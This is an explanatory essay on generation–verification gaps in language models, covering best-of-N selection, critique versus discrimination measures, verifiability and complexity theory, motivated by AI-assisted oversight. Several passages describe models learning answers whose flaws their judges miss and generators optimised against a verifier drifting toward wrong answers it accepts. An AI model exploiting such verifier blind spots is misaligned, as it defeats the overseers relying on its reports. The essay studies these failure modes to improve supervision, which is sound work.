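# Generation–verification gaps in summaries, code and mathematics: how they depend on whether answers can be checked

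## Producing, judging and criticising an answer, and how the gaps between them are measured

Language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. A model that writes dull stories may still pick the better of two stories, and a model that gets a sum wrong may find the error when it rereads its working. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Developers care about it because a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones can keep the good ones and learn from them. People who work on AI safety also care about it because they hope to use models to help supervise models whose work has become too hard for a person to assess alone.

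Much of that supervision relies on human judgement. Developers collect people's verdicts on a model's answers and train the model to give answers that people approve of. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that people miss some bugs when they review a large program and some false statements when they check a long essay, so a model may learn to give answers that look good but contain errors its judges systematically miss. The proposed remedy is assisted evaluation, in which a person still makes the final judgement but has help from another model, or from the same model in a second role. The assistant might summarise the chapters of a book that the person has no time to read, or describe what seems to be wrong with an answer.

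For AI-assisted judging to work, checking the assistance has to be easier than checking the original work, and the assistant's ability to find flaws has to keep up as the models producing the answers get better at work whose flaws are hard to see. The practical question is whether judging with AI help stays ahead of producing answers as models improve. Both abilities change at once, and comparing them requires a common scale. Several groups have put them on one, using methods that look similar but can give quite different numbers.

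### Sampling, selecting and training

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and each run draws one of them, which is called sampling. Five runs on the same question can therefore produce five different answers, some right and some wrong. A verifier is a model that judges an answer without access to the correct one. It can improve on the generator by choosing among the sampled answers only if they differ.

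The simplest way to choose is best-of-N, which samples N answers, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a toy model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With a perfect scorer, best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N draws produce it, which has a probability of 1 in 2^N. Five draws therefore raise the chance of returning the better output from 50% to about 97%, without further training.

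Real scorers are imperfect, and the benefit of selection depends directly on how good they are. If answer quality and the verifier's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them, selection yields ρ times the gain that a perfect verifier would deliver. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) checks this rule in a simulation with 4,096 samples per question, where a verifier whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality achieved 50.2% of the perfect verifier's gain. The set-up is idealised and leaves out a good deal.

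Many scores come from a reward model. People compare answers, and developers train the model to predict which ones people prefer. Developers then use its scores to rank new samples, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the generator tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why reinforcement learning with a reward model works better than training the generator directly on the same preferences, given that passing data through a reward model can only lose information. They find most support for an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, in which a simple judge is easier to learn than a good generator, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among the generators that such a judge would rate highly.

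Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, such as an answer key, a test suite for a program, or a proof checker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the hard part of learning from human preferences is recovering a reward from noisy comparisons. A checker gives a much cleaner signal, but correct answers may be rare, so the hard part becomes finding any. The same overview adds that even a clean reward usually covers only a narrow notion of quality, so a program can pass its tests and still be badly written.

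### Verdicts and critiques

A supervisor needs to know what is wrong with an answer as well as how a verifier scores it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish discrimination, which is judging whether an answer has a flaw, from critique, which is stating the flaw. One question in their data is about the setting of a short story whose narrator serves a quiet, odd king, who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. One answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom. A discriminator reports only that this answer is flawed, while the critique states that it should mention the video game. A person can quickly check the critique against the story, but with only the verdict they have to trust it or redo the work.

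They measure all the abilities by the quality of the answer that comes out at the end:

- G, for generation, is the average quality of a single sample.
- D, for discrimination, is the average quality of the best of N samples when the discriminator does the ranking. The ranking uses the probability the model gives to "yes, this has a flaw" as a share of its combined probability for yes and no.
- C, for critique, is the average quality of the best of N samples when critiques do the ranking. The model writes a critique of each sample, a person decides whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the sample that comes off best wins.

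The GD gap is D minus G, the GC gap is C minus G, and the CD gap is D minus C, so a positive gap means the ability named by the second letter is greater. The GD gap is the sum of the other two. A positive GD gap means a discriminator can improve the generator's output, and a positive GC gap means human-checked critiques can improve it too. A positive CD gap means the model can detect flaws that it fails to explain convincingly to a person. This is the worrying gap for assisted evaluation, because the explanation is what the person receives.

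Critiques could also expose flaws that verdicts miss. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common type of security vulnerability that nobody has yet discovered. A discriminator trained on human labels would learn to pass code that contains it, because the labelers passed such code. A model trained to predict which criticisms a person could confirm might still point it out. They call this part of their discussion highly speculative, but it explains why they wanted to push critique ability as far as possible even where discriminators score better.

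C can exceed D because of how the two are measured, even though a model that can explain a flaw should also be able to recognise it. When C is measured, a person rejects invalid critiques, so the model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in and leave the person to judge it. D is measured without this help. A negative CD gap on an easy task may therefore reflect the person's contribution more than the model's skill at criticism. One variant removes the person and ranks answers by the model's own estimate of whether its critique is helpful.

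Best-of-N is used because answering and judging are different tasks, so how often a model answers correctly can't be compared directly with how often it judges correctly. A yes/no judge that guesses at random gets half its verdicts right if right and wrong answers are equally common. They usually aren't, and the mix shifts from one model to the next because better generators make fewer mistakes. A judge can also score well by telling hard questions from easy ones, which doesn't help someone choosing between two answers to the same question.

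In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare generation and verification accuracy directly, using questions such as the capital of France. To correct for guessing, they subtract from the verification score what a judge would get by always giving the same verdict. If only one candidate answer in ten is wrong, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time, so only accuracy above 90% counts. The result also depends on which wrong answers the experimenter offers, since "banana" is much easier to reject than "London".

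### Why a perfect selector wins 75% of the time

Saunders and colleagues measure quality by ratings from 1 to 7, the share of answers in which nobody finds a flaw, and the win rate. The win rate is how often the selected answer beats an ordinary sample from the same generator, with a tie counting as half a win. On this measure, G is 50% by construction, and even a perfect selector can't score 100%, because the selected answer is sometimes compared with itself.

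Take N = 2 and pick the opponent at random from the same two samples. Half the time the opponent is the worse answer, and the selected answer wins. The other half of the time the opponent is the selected answer itself, which is a tie. The expected score is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. In general the opponent is the selected answer with probability 1/N, worth half a win, and a worse answer otherwise:

(1 − 1/N) + ½ × 1/N = 1 − 1/(2N)

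That gives 87.5% for N = 4 and 93.75% for N = 8. A discriminator with a 60% win rate at N = 2 is therefore 10 percentage points above chance out of a possible 25, rather than a possible 50.

The ceiling changes if the opponent is a fresh sample that was not among the N. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate is then at most N/(N + 1). The fresh sample and the N candidates are N + 1 draws from the same source, each equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins at least 1/(N + 1) of the time on average. At N = 2 the limit is two thirds, so a win rate of 66% is close to perfect, though it would be unremarkable with the other kind of opponent. Readers comparing figures from two papers therefore need to know which opponent each one used.

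Ties lower the maximum win rate further. Where an answer is simply right or wrong, the win rate equals (1 + A − a)/2, where a is the generator's accuracy and A is the accuracy after selection. If a generator is right 60% of the time, a perfect choice between two samples fails only when both are wrong, which happens 16% of the time. A is then 84% and the win rate is 62%, the highest any verifier can reach with two samples from this generator.

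### The gap as improvement after filtering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, drop the contest between answers and work with average quality. Let u(x, y) be the true quality, or utility, of answer y to prompt x, and let J(f) be the average utility of the answers that generator f gives. A verifier g assigns each answer a score û(x, y), which stands in for the unknown u. A function w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 if the score clears a threshold and 0 if it does not, which amounts to throwing the rejected answers away. Write f[w(û)] for the generator after this filtering: each answer keeps its old probability multiplied by its weight, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The generation–verification gap is then

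gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

In words, this gap is the average quality of the answers after the verifier has filtered them, minus the average quality before. The generator and the verifier may be the same model or different ones. Best-of-N selection fits the same pattern. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap for short fiction and health advice as the expected quality of the answer a model selects from N of its own, minus the expected quality of a single sampled answer. The GD gap also has this form if one measures quality by ratings or accuracy rather than wins.

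Song and colleagues give the example of a word problem. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and yesterday did 50 minutes. How much did she earn? The generator produces five answers. Three get $10, one by converting 50 minutes to 0.833 hours, one by using 5/6 of an hour, and one by working out a rate of $0.20 a minute. The other two treat 50 minutes as half an hour. One of them gets $6, and the other adds a $2 bonus that isn't in the problem and gets $8. Three of the five answers are correct, so J(f) is 60%.

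A model then judges the five answers. It correctly accepts the 0.833-hour and 5/6 answers and correctly rejects the $6 answer. But it wrongly rejects the per-minute answer, because it marks a correct first step as wrong, and it wrongly accepts the answer with the invented bonus. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, or 66.7%, compared with 60% of the original five. The gap is 6.7 percentage points, a small improvement from a verifier that got three of its five verdicts right.

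For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between weight and utility, divided by the average weight. In this example, the share of answers both accepted and correct is 0.4, while the share accepted and the share correct are each 0.6. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.04, and 0.04/0.6 gives the same 6.7 points as before. The gap is positive when the verifier's weights rise with true quality and negative when they fall as quality rises. A verifier's overall strictness or leniency does not by itself produce a gap.

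The relative gap is the improvement divided by the room left for improvement, U_max − J, where U_max is the best possible utility. In the babysitting problem the room is 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or one sixth. Song and colleagues compute this ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios, which can give a very different result from dividing the average improvement by the average room. If filtering takes one prompt from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 95%, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.35. Dividing the average improvement by the average room would give 0.25. Averaging the ratios also gives a lot of influence to prompts that start near the maximum. A fall from 90% to 80% has a ratio of −1, which cancels out five prompts that rose from 50% to 60%.

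Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a measure they call verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It is based on rejection sampling, which means drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. In the babysitting example, verifier gain is 66.7% − 60%, or 6.7 percentage points, the same as the gap. The two measures are equal whenever there is one prompt and a yes/no verdict.

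Verifier gain and the gap as Song and colleagues define it differ over a whole dataset, because verifier gain pools the answers to all the questions. Suppose a generator gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time. A verifier accepts every answer to the easy question and a random tenth of the answers to the hard one. About 83% of the answers it accepts are correct, against 50% overall, a verifier gain of 33 points. But the filtering doesn't improve accuracy on either question, so Song and colleagues' gap is zero. This is an extreme case. When Lu and colleagues tested actual resampling with 144 pairings of generator and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per question, verifier gain did predict the improvement. Saunders and colleagues ranked only answers to the same question to avoid confusing question difficulty with answer quality.

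*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "generation–verification gap" for nearly the opposite quantity, Pass@K minus the success rate. Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct, and the success rate is the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. A large gap in this sense means that the verifier often failed to pick a correct answer when one was available. With the five babysitting answers, Pass@5 is 100%. If the final pick is a random one of the accepted answers, the success rate is 66.7% and this gap is 33.3 points. A random pick from all five answers would be correct 60% of the time, so the verifier adds 6.7 points out of a possible 40. Song and colleagues measure that gain, and "gap" has that meaning from here on.

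### Why accuracy gets in the way

Song and colleagues point out that if a generator is already right 99% of the time, the gap cannot exceed 0.01 however good the verifier is, because accuracy cannot rise above 100%. The few remaining errors are also likely to be subtle, so catching them takes a stronger verifier.

The formula that Lu and colleagues give for the share of correct answers among the accepted ones makes it possible to see the arithmetic alone. Let a be the generator's accuracy, T the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share correct after filtering is aT / (aT + (1 − a)F). For the babysitting example T is 2/3 and F is 1/2, which returns 66.7% as it should. Now fix a better verifier, one that always accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and vary only the generator:

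| Generator's accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Absolute gap (points) | Share of the remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 | 9% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 22.9 | 29% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 | 50% |
| 80% | 92.3% | 12.3 | 62% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 66% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 66% |

The same verifier adds 25 points to the accuracy of a middling generator but less than one point to that of an excellent one, so absolute gaps cannot be used to rank domains in which generators perform at different levels. If a study reports a gap of 12 points in one domain and 3 in another, verification may be harder in the second domain, or the generator may only be better there. Readers cannot tell which without the accuracies. The same problem arises when a gap narrows from one generation of models to the next.

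Song and colleagues introduced the relative gap, which divides the gap by the remaining room for improvement, to remove the ceiling. Accuracy still influences it. In the last column, the relative gap rises from 9% to 66% although the verifier's two acceptance rates never change. A relative gap that rises as models improve is therefore weaker evidence of better verification than it appears, and the acceptance rates are worth checking wherever a study reports them.

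The relative gap also requires a best possible score. This is 1 for an arithmetic problem, meaning a correct answer, but for a short story it is the top of whatever scale the judges use, and a story with full marks could still be improved.

### The reference standard

Every definition above contains a term for the true quality of an answer. It appears as u in Song and colleagues' formula, as "correct" in verifier gain, and as a person's preference in the win rate. Whatever an experimenter uses for that term is the experiment's reference standard, and the same formula can give different results with different standards.

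In some domains, a checker can judge answers. Lu and colleagues compare a model's final answer with the answer key, and for Sudoku they test the completed grid against the rules. Song and colleagues count a response to a mathematics problem as correct if it ends in the right number, which checks the number but not the reasoning. A domain is checkable if it has a checker for the property that matters. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, checkers that are accurate, take little compute to run and can't be fooled by a trained generator exist only for things like formal proofs, program execution and the rules of games.

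In judged domains, the reference standard is the judgement of a person or a model. Davidson and colleagues similarly separate factual and computational gaps, which can be measured cleanly against ground truth, from "aesthetic" gaps, where quality is hard to measure cleanly. For fiction, Motwani and colleagues treat the judgements of GPT-5.2, a stronger model than the ones they study, as ground truth. Saunders and colleagues wrote programs to mark synthetic puzzles but relied on paid labelers for summaries, and they concede that they had no robust or objective process for validating the quality of the summaries. As a compromise, they suggest taking the answers of more knowledgeable people as ground truth and testing how well less knowledgeable people do with a model's help, although this standard would still depend on judgement.

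The babysitting problem shows how much the measured gap can depend on who supplies the truth, even when the answers and the verifier stay the same. Suppose a second model replaced the answer key. If it made the same two mistakes as the verifier, approving the invented bonus and faulting the per-minute calculation, it would still mark 60% of the original answers correct. But it would mark all three accepted answers correct, so the measured gap would be 40 points instead of the real 6.7. If it made different mistakes, reversing one verdict in five at random, the measured gap would shrink to 4 points on average. Anyone can find the real gap here by multiplying $12 by 5/6 and checking the answers against the result, but the only way to check a summary or a short story is to use another judge.

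## What makes a task verifiable

Researchers often call a task verifiable as if that were a single property. The word runs together at least four, and a task can have one of them while lacking another:

- Checking an answer takes less computation than finding one.
- A checker exists, so an automatic procedure can settle correctness.
- There is a fact of the matter about which answers are right.
- A model can judge answers correctly without the checker.

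A program can check a completed Sudoku grid with much less computation than it takes to solve the puzzle, by looking for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes. A language model reading the same grid can still miss a repeat. A program can also check the sum of two 900-digit numbers by adding them, but the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking such a sum takes about as much work as computing it.

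Other tasks have a right answer but no quick or easy way to check it. Wei notes that it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli benefits the general population. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes a case where the answer is hard to find even after the outcome is known. A hundred workers each contribute to an expensive product, it fails at launch, and the worker who built one connector can't tell whether the connector caused the failure. Finding out would be a large project in itself.

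A model can also judge answers well when checking them takes no less computation than producing them. For example, recognising Paris as the capital of France takes a model about as much computation as recalling it. A model might reliably predict which of two story plots most readers will prefer. Its prediction would be correct only in the sense that it agrees with the majority, because nobody can point to a fact that makes the other readers wrong.

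The generation–verification gap depends directly on how well the model judges answers. The model may judge better when checking an answer takes less computation than producing one. A checker lets researchers measure the gap and developers train on the task. But neither easier computation nor a checker guarantees a large gap.

### P versus NP and its limits

Much of the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether everything in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists believe that some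 problems in NP are not in P, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose someone wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does almost instantly. Nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one.

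P versus NP concerns worst cases, however. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of such a problem, but the instances people care about may still be easy. Fortnow points out that neural networks could work fine on those instances even if P ≠ NP, and that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use. The question doesn't apply to an ordinary Sudoku, because it concerns how effort grows with problem size and a 9×9 grid has only one size.

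Recent results on 3-SAT show that worst-case theory can change a great deal without changing practice. The input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the solver has to set every variable so that all the conditions hold. Reading through the list is enough to check a proposed setting, but n variables have 2^n possible settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with n. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with an algorithm that runs in time 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n.

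OpenAI had announced a similar algorithm a day earlier. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new method will ever beat the technique behind today's practical solvers. Although a central belief about the difficulty of 3-SAT turned out to be false, the 3-SAT problems people solve in practice are as hard as before.

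NP also requires an exact check, and it guarantees short evidence only for "yes" answers. A setting of the variables that satisfies a 3-SAT problem proves that it has a solution, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every problem without one. A supervisor trying to confirm that a plan has no hidden flaw is in a similar position, because this isn't easy even when the whole plan is visible.

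For many everyday questions, nobody can write down an exact check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of finding the fridge that best serves the buyer's long-term values, which it places outside NP. A commenter replies that the problem has no formal statement, so complexity classes don't apply to it. The commenter seems right, and the same reasoning applies to choosing the better of two story plots.

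Finally, complexity theory describes algorithms, and a language model need not follow the algorithm that makes checking fast. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A proposed product can be checked with about three million, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so twenty repetitions, which take about 60 million multiplications, reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. Both solving and checking take polynomial time here, so the difference doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. A model that checks the product by redoing the multiplication saves no work and can make the same mistakes as the generator.

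The same function can produce some tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find, and others whose answers aren't. A hash function turns a file into a short string of digits, called a hash, and its designers try to make it impossible to work backwards. If someone finds a file with a particular hash, one run of the function is enough to confirm it. But when the task is to compute the hash of a given file, checking the answer generally means running the function again.

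| Task | Does checking save computation? | Possible checker | What an unaided model needs in order to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Usually | The rules | To compare the digits without a slip |
| 3-SAT | Yes, in the worst case, as far as anyone knows | The list of conditions | To read every condition accurately |
| Matrix multiplication | Yes, with the random test | A short program | To use the random test, or redo the work |
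| Adding two 900-digit numbers | No | A short program | To add hundreds of columns without a slip |
| Computing a hash | No | A second run | To work through the function by hand |
| Inverting a hash | Yes, enormously | One run of the function | To work through the function by hand |
| Trivia | Hardly | An answer key | To know the fact, or to recognise it |
| Story plot | Unclear | None | To share the readers' taste |

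### Where checkers come from

People can make a task more verifiable by preparing materials for checking answers in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a programming problem, which make each attempt quick to check. Preparation helps less with a request like "Name a Dutch soccer player", because a list of famous players might not include a correct answer.

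To make an answer key, someone has to solve each question once, and the key can then be used to check many attempts. This suits training, where a model may try the same question thousands of times. A key is less useful for supervising new work because it covers only questions that someone has already answered. In contrast, we can use the rules of Sudoku or the conditions of a 3-SAT problem to check a solution to a puzzle nobody has solved before.

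A checker also tests only what it was written to test. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that people may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the computer verifies a theorem they didn't intend. Szeider checked OpenAI's 3-SAT result for this problem and found that the Lean statement was correct, though it gave a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem.

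Everyday software leaves more room for a mismatch between what is checked and what people want. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. They can see whether photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, and a set of tests can miss such problems too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, treats every verifier as a proxy for what people want. It assesses verifiers on scalability, faithfulness and robustness, and argues that the central challenge is to achieve all three at once. For example, a test suite that runs in a second may be very scalable but still miss much of what the customer cares about.

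### The verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It has five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can be checked at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the solution's real quality as closely as possible.
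5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

The reasoning is that a model learns most when it can make many small adjustments during training, each based on a clear signal. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, where every candidate has an exact score. Wei predicted that AI would solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

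Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to score, so this record shows little about progress on tasks that are hard to score.

Progress in mathematics since then has roughly fit the law. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and hoped that AI might one day fill in and verify the details of a research paper's proofs. By November 2026 Fortnow admitted to not having imagined that models would find the proofs themselves. Anthropic's model Fable also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when polynomial maps have inverses. In *Verification Is the Real Capability*, highlearningrate (2026) writes that the counterexample fits in one tweet, and that anyone can confirm it by computing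 a determinant and seeing that different inputs give the same output. But these successes don't separate the effect of verifiability from other possible causes, such as the effort companies have put into mathematics.

Inverting a hash shows why the condition about ranking solutions matters. The task has an objective answer and a fast, exact check that can run on millions of guesses at once. But a guess whose hash differs from the target by one digit is no closer to being right than any other, so wrong guesses provide no signal for training. Wei notes that averaging pass/fail results over many examples can supply a continuous reward, but this helps only if some attempts pass. The law also covers only solvable tasks, which makes it hard to refute, since any failure might mean the task was impossible.

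The verifier's law predicts which tasks AI will learn to do well, not how large the generation–verification gap will be. Adding 900-digit numbers meets Wei's conditions for easy training, even though checking the sum is no easier than computing it. Successful training against a checker can also shrink the gap, because a verifier can add little when the generator is nearly always right. The checker is used during training, while the gap measures how well a model judges answers without it. A domain could therefore fit the law perfectly and show almost no gap.

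### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers use one name for several phenomena, and sort gaps into at least three classes with different origins.

Factual gaps arise between recalling something and recognising it, a difference psychologists have long studied in people. Davidson and colleagues give two reasons to expect this gap in language models. Learning to separate right answers from wrong ones is generally easier than learning the full distribution of questions and answers. A verdict also requires choosing among only a few tokens, the word fragments that models produce, while an answer is a sequence in which any step can go wrong. In their training experiments, models could confirm invented facts before they could state them, which fits both explanations. But verdicts on proofs and stories are just as short, so the length of the verdict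 can't explain why factual gaps differ from other gaps.

They trace computational gaps to P versus NP and describe generation as "provably harder" than checking for many problems. This claim is too strong because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. P versus NP also can't explain fast checks for problems already in P, such as the random test for matrix multiplication. Experimenters also can't easily trace computational gaps to particular training data, because models seem to learn their reasoning procedures from many scattered examples.

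Davidson and colleagues explain aesthetic gaps mostly by analogy. People can recognise that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to explain why or write anything like it. Similarly, language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. Davidson and colleagues presume that the models' ability to recognise better output draws on even more diffuse training data.

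One answer can involve all of these. A summary of a company's accounts might name the wrong chief executive, add up the debts incorrectly and leave out what matters most to investors. A model could get better at catching the first two errors and still be just as likely to miss the omission. If the causes differ as much as Davidson and colleagues suggest, improvement in one class is weak evidence of improvement in another, unless both come from a shared ability.

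### Whether verification is easier in general

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a LessWrong post, argues that the intuition from P versus NP that verification is easier than generation rests on a selection effect, because a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. The post's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints a single word will do, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

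In this example, the writer needs only one halting program of their choice, while the verifier has to judge any program that someone might submit. A commenter on the post compares this to making a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Anyone can do it by making a 12-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments. The commenter suggests asking for a taller pile. Similarly, a supervisor who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for one that obviously does, such as a program with no loops or recursive calls.

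This kind of caution can make accepted answers much more reliable. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts 30% of the correct ones and only 1% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted answers are then correct, but the generator needs six to seven attempts on average to get one accepted. The method works only if the verifier is uncertain about the answers it might misjudge, so it doesn't protect against wrong answers that look plainly right.

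The generator can also supply evidence with its answer. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but a verifier who sees only the product has no known fast way to confirm that it has exactly two without factoring it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product as practically impossible. If the generator also provides the two primes, the verifier only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime. Another commenter objects that verification in P versus NP always meant checking evidence of this sort, and that whoever wrote a halting program could be asked to provide it.

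Verifying an answer to a fixed yes/no problem is never harder than solving the problem, because the verifier can ignore any evidence given for the answer and solve the problem directly. The same is true of a sum, which the verifier can redo and compare. But redoing the task doesn't help much when there are many good answers, since a verifier who writes a second story learns very little about the quality of the first.

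The post's author replied that verification gets hard when there is an adversary, because the verifier then faces inputs chosen to fool it. An adversary can avoid the doubtful cases that a cautious verifier would send back. The author's example was secure software, which is easier to write than to verify. The commenter who had proposed the taller pile agreed that verifying arbitrary software is very hard, since an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere while the defender has to search everywhere. But the commenter argued that confirming a specific flaw is usually easy once someone points to it. As evidence, the commenter cited the Underhanded C competition, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The commenter had looked at some of the entries and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them.

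This is the reasoning behind AI-written critiques, and it has two limits. Confirming and fixing flaws one by one never shows that none remain. Also, people can settle a dispute about a security flaw by carrying out the attack, but they have no such test for whether a summary misleads its readers. The author suspected that hard-to-verify flaws might be common and rarely noticed, in which case a lack of known examples would prove little. The commenter proposed looking for them in domains where the truth is available, which leaves it uncertain how common they are elsewhere.

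A generator can act as an adversary without intending to deceive. Training it to earn high scores from a verifier favours whatever answers score well, including wrong ones that the verifier accepts. *The Verification Horizon* identifies this as a basic difficulty, because optimisation widens the difference between the verifier's scores and what people wanted. A verifier that reliably judges a generator's ordinary answers may therefore do much worse after developers train the generator against it.

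## Summaries and synthetic problems measured by one method in 2022

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues used one method to measure the gaps between generation, discrimination and critique on summaries, which people scored, and on four kinds of puzzle, which a program scored. Language models have changed so much since then that the numbers are mostly of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because it shows how many other things can change when researchers move from a task with a checker to one without.

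### The tasks

The human-judged task was topic-based summarisation, in which a model reads a passage and summarises what it says about one topic, such as the setting of a story. Paid labelers wrote over 6,000 questions of this kind, with answers, about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. They also criticised the models' summaries, judged whether the models' critiques were helpful, and rewrote flawed summaries. Saunders and colleagues trained each model to imitate the labelers at all of these jobs at once. They expected that a model trained both to write and to criticise summaries would be able to point out any flaw it could recognise as a writer.

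Saunders and colleagues repeated the training with five pre-trained models. The models had learned from different data, which made their sizes hard to compare, so they ranked the models by how well each predicted the labelers' text after training. "Scale" in their results means this ranking.

The checkable tasks were synthetic, and each had its own form of critique:

| Task | What the model does | What a critique has to state |
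|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Finds values that satisfy a list of conditions | A condition that the values don't satisfy |
| Alphabetize | Sorts a list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answers multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

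For example, if a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, a valid critique says that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The researchers wrote programs that supplied correct answers and critiques for training and marked the models' attempts. They adjusted settings such as the number of digits until each task was difficult but possible for most of the models. They chose tasks where checking a critique is easier than checking an answer, so these four tasks don't represent checkable problems in general.

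### The measured gaps

Each model produced two answers to a question. One answer was selected using the model's discriminator, and, separately, one was selected using its critiques after a labeler or the program had checked those critiques. Both methods beat choosing an answer at random, so the GD and GC gaps were positive on every task, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, both gaps may have grown slightly with scale.

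The CD gap is positive when the answers chosen with the discriminator are better than those chosen with critiques. It was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, and negative for addition, RACE and, according to an appendix, alphabetising. On summaries, the gap was about the same for all five models. On most of the synthetic tasks it may have fallen with scale, as critiques either caught up with the discriminator or moved further ahead of it. On RACE it seemed to rise, although choosing answers with critiques already worked almost as well there as choosing them with the program. Saunders and colleagues concluded that gaps are task-specific and that nobody could yet say whether the CD gap can be closed in general. They expected it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

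The gap on summaries stayed flat because critiques and discrimination improved at similar rates. Labelers found flaws in the best models' summaries around 20% less often than in the smallest models', which made the best models' work harder to criticise, but they still rated larger models' critiques of their own summaries as more helpful. The results on the synthetic tasks were less clear, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think that the improvement in critiques with scale was a fundamental trend. Even their best critic wrote critiques that were substantially less helpful than people's.

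Larger models could also use their critiques to improve their own summaries, while small models could not. This was weak evidence that the critiques were good, because a model did about as well or better when it rewrote a summary several times without a critique and kept the version it rated best.

### Why critiques sometimes beat the discriminator

Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps came from how C is measured, since the program or the labeler helps the critic by throwing out its invalid critiques.

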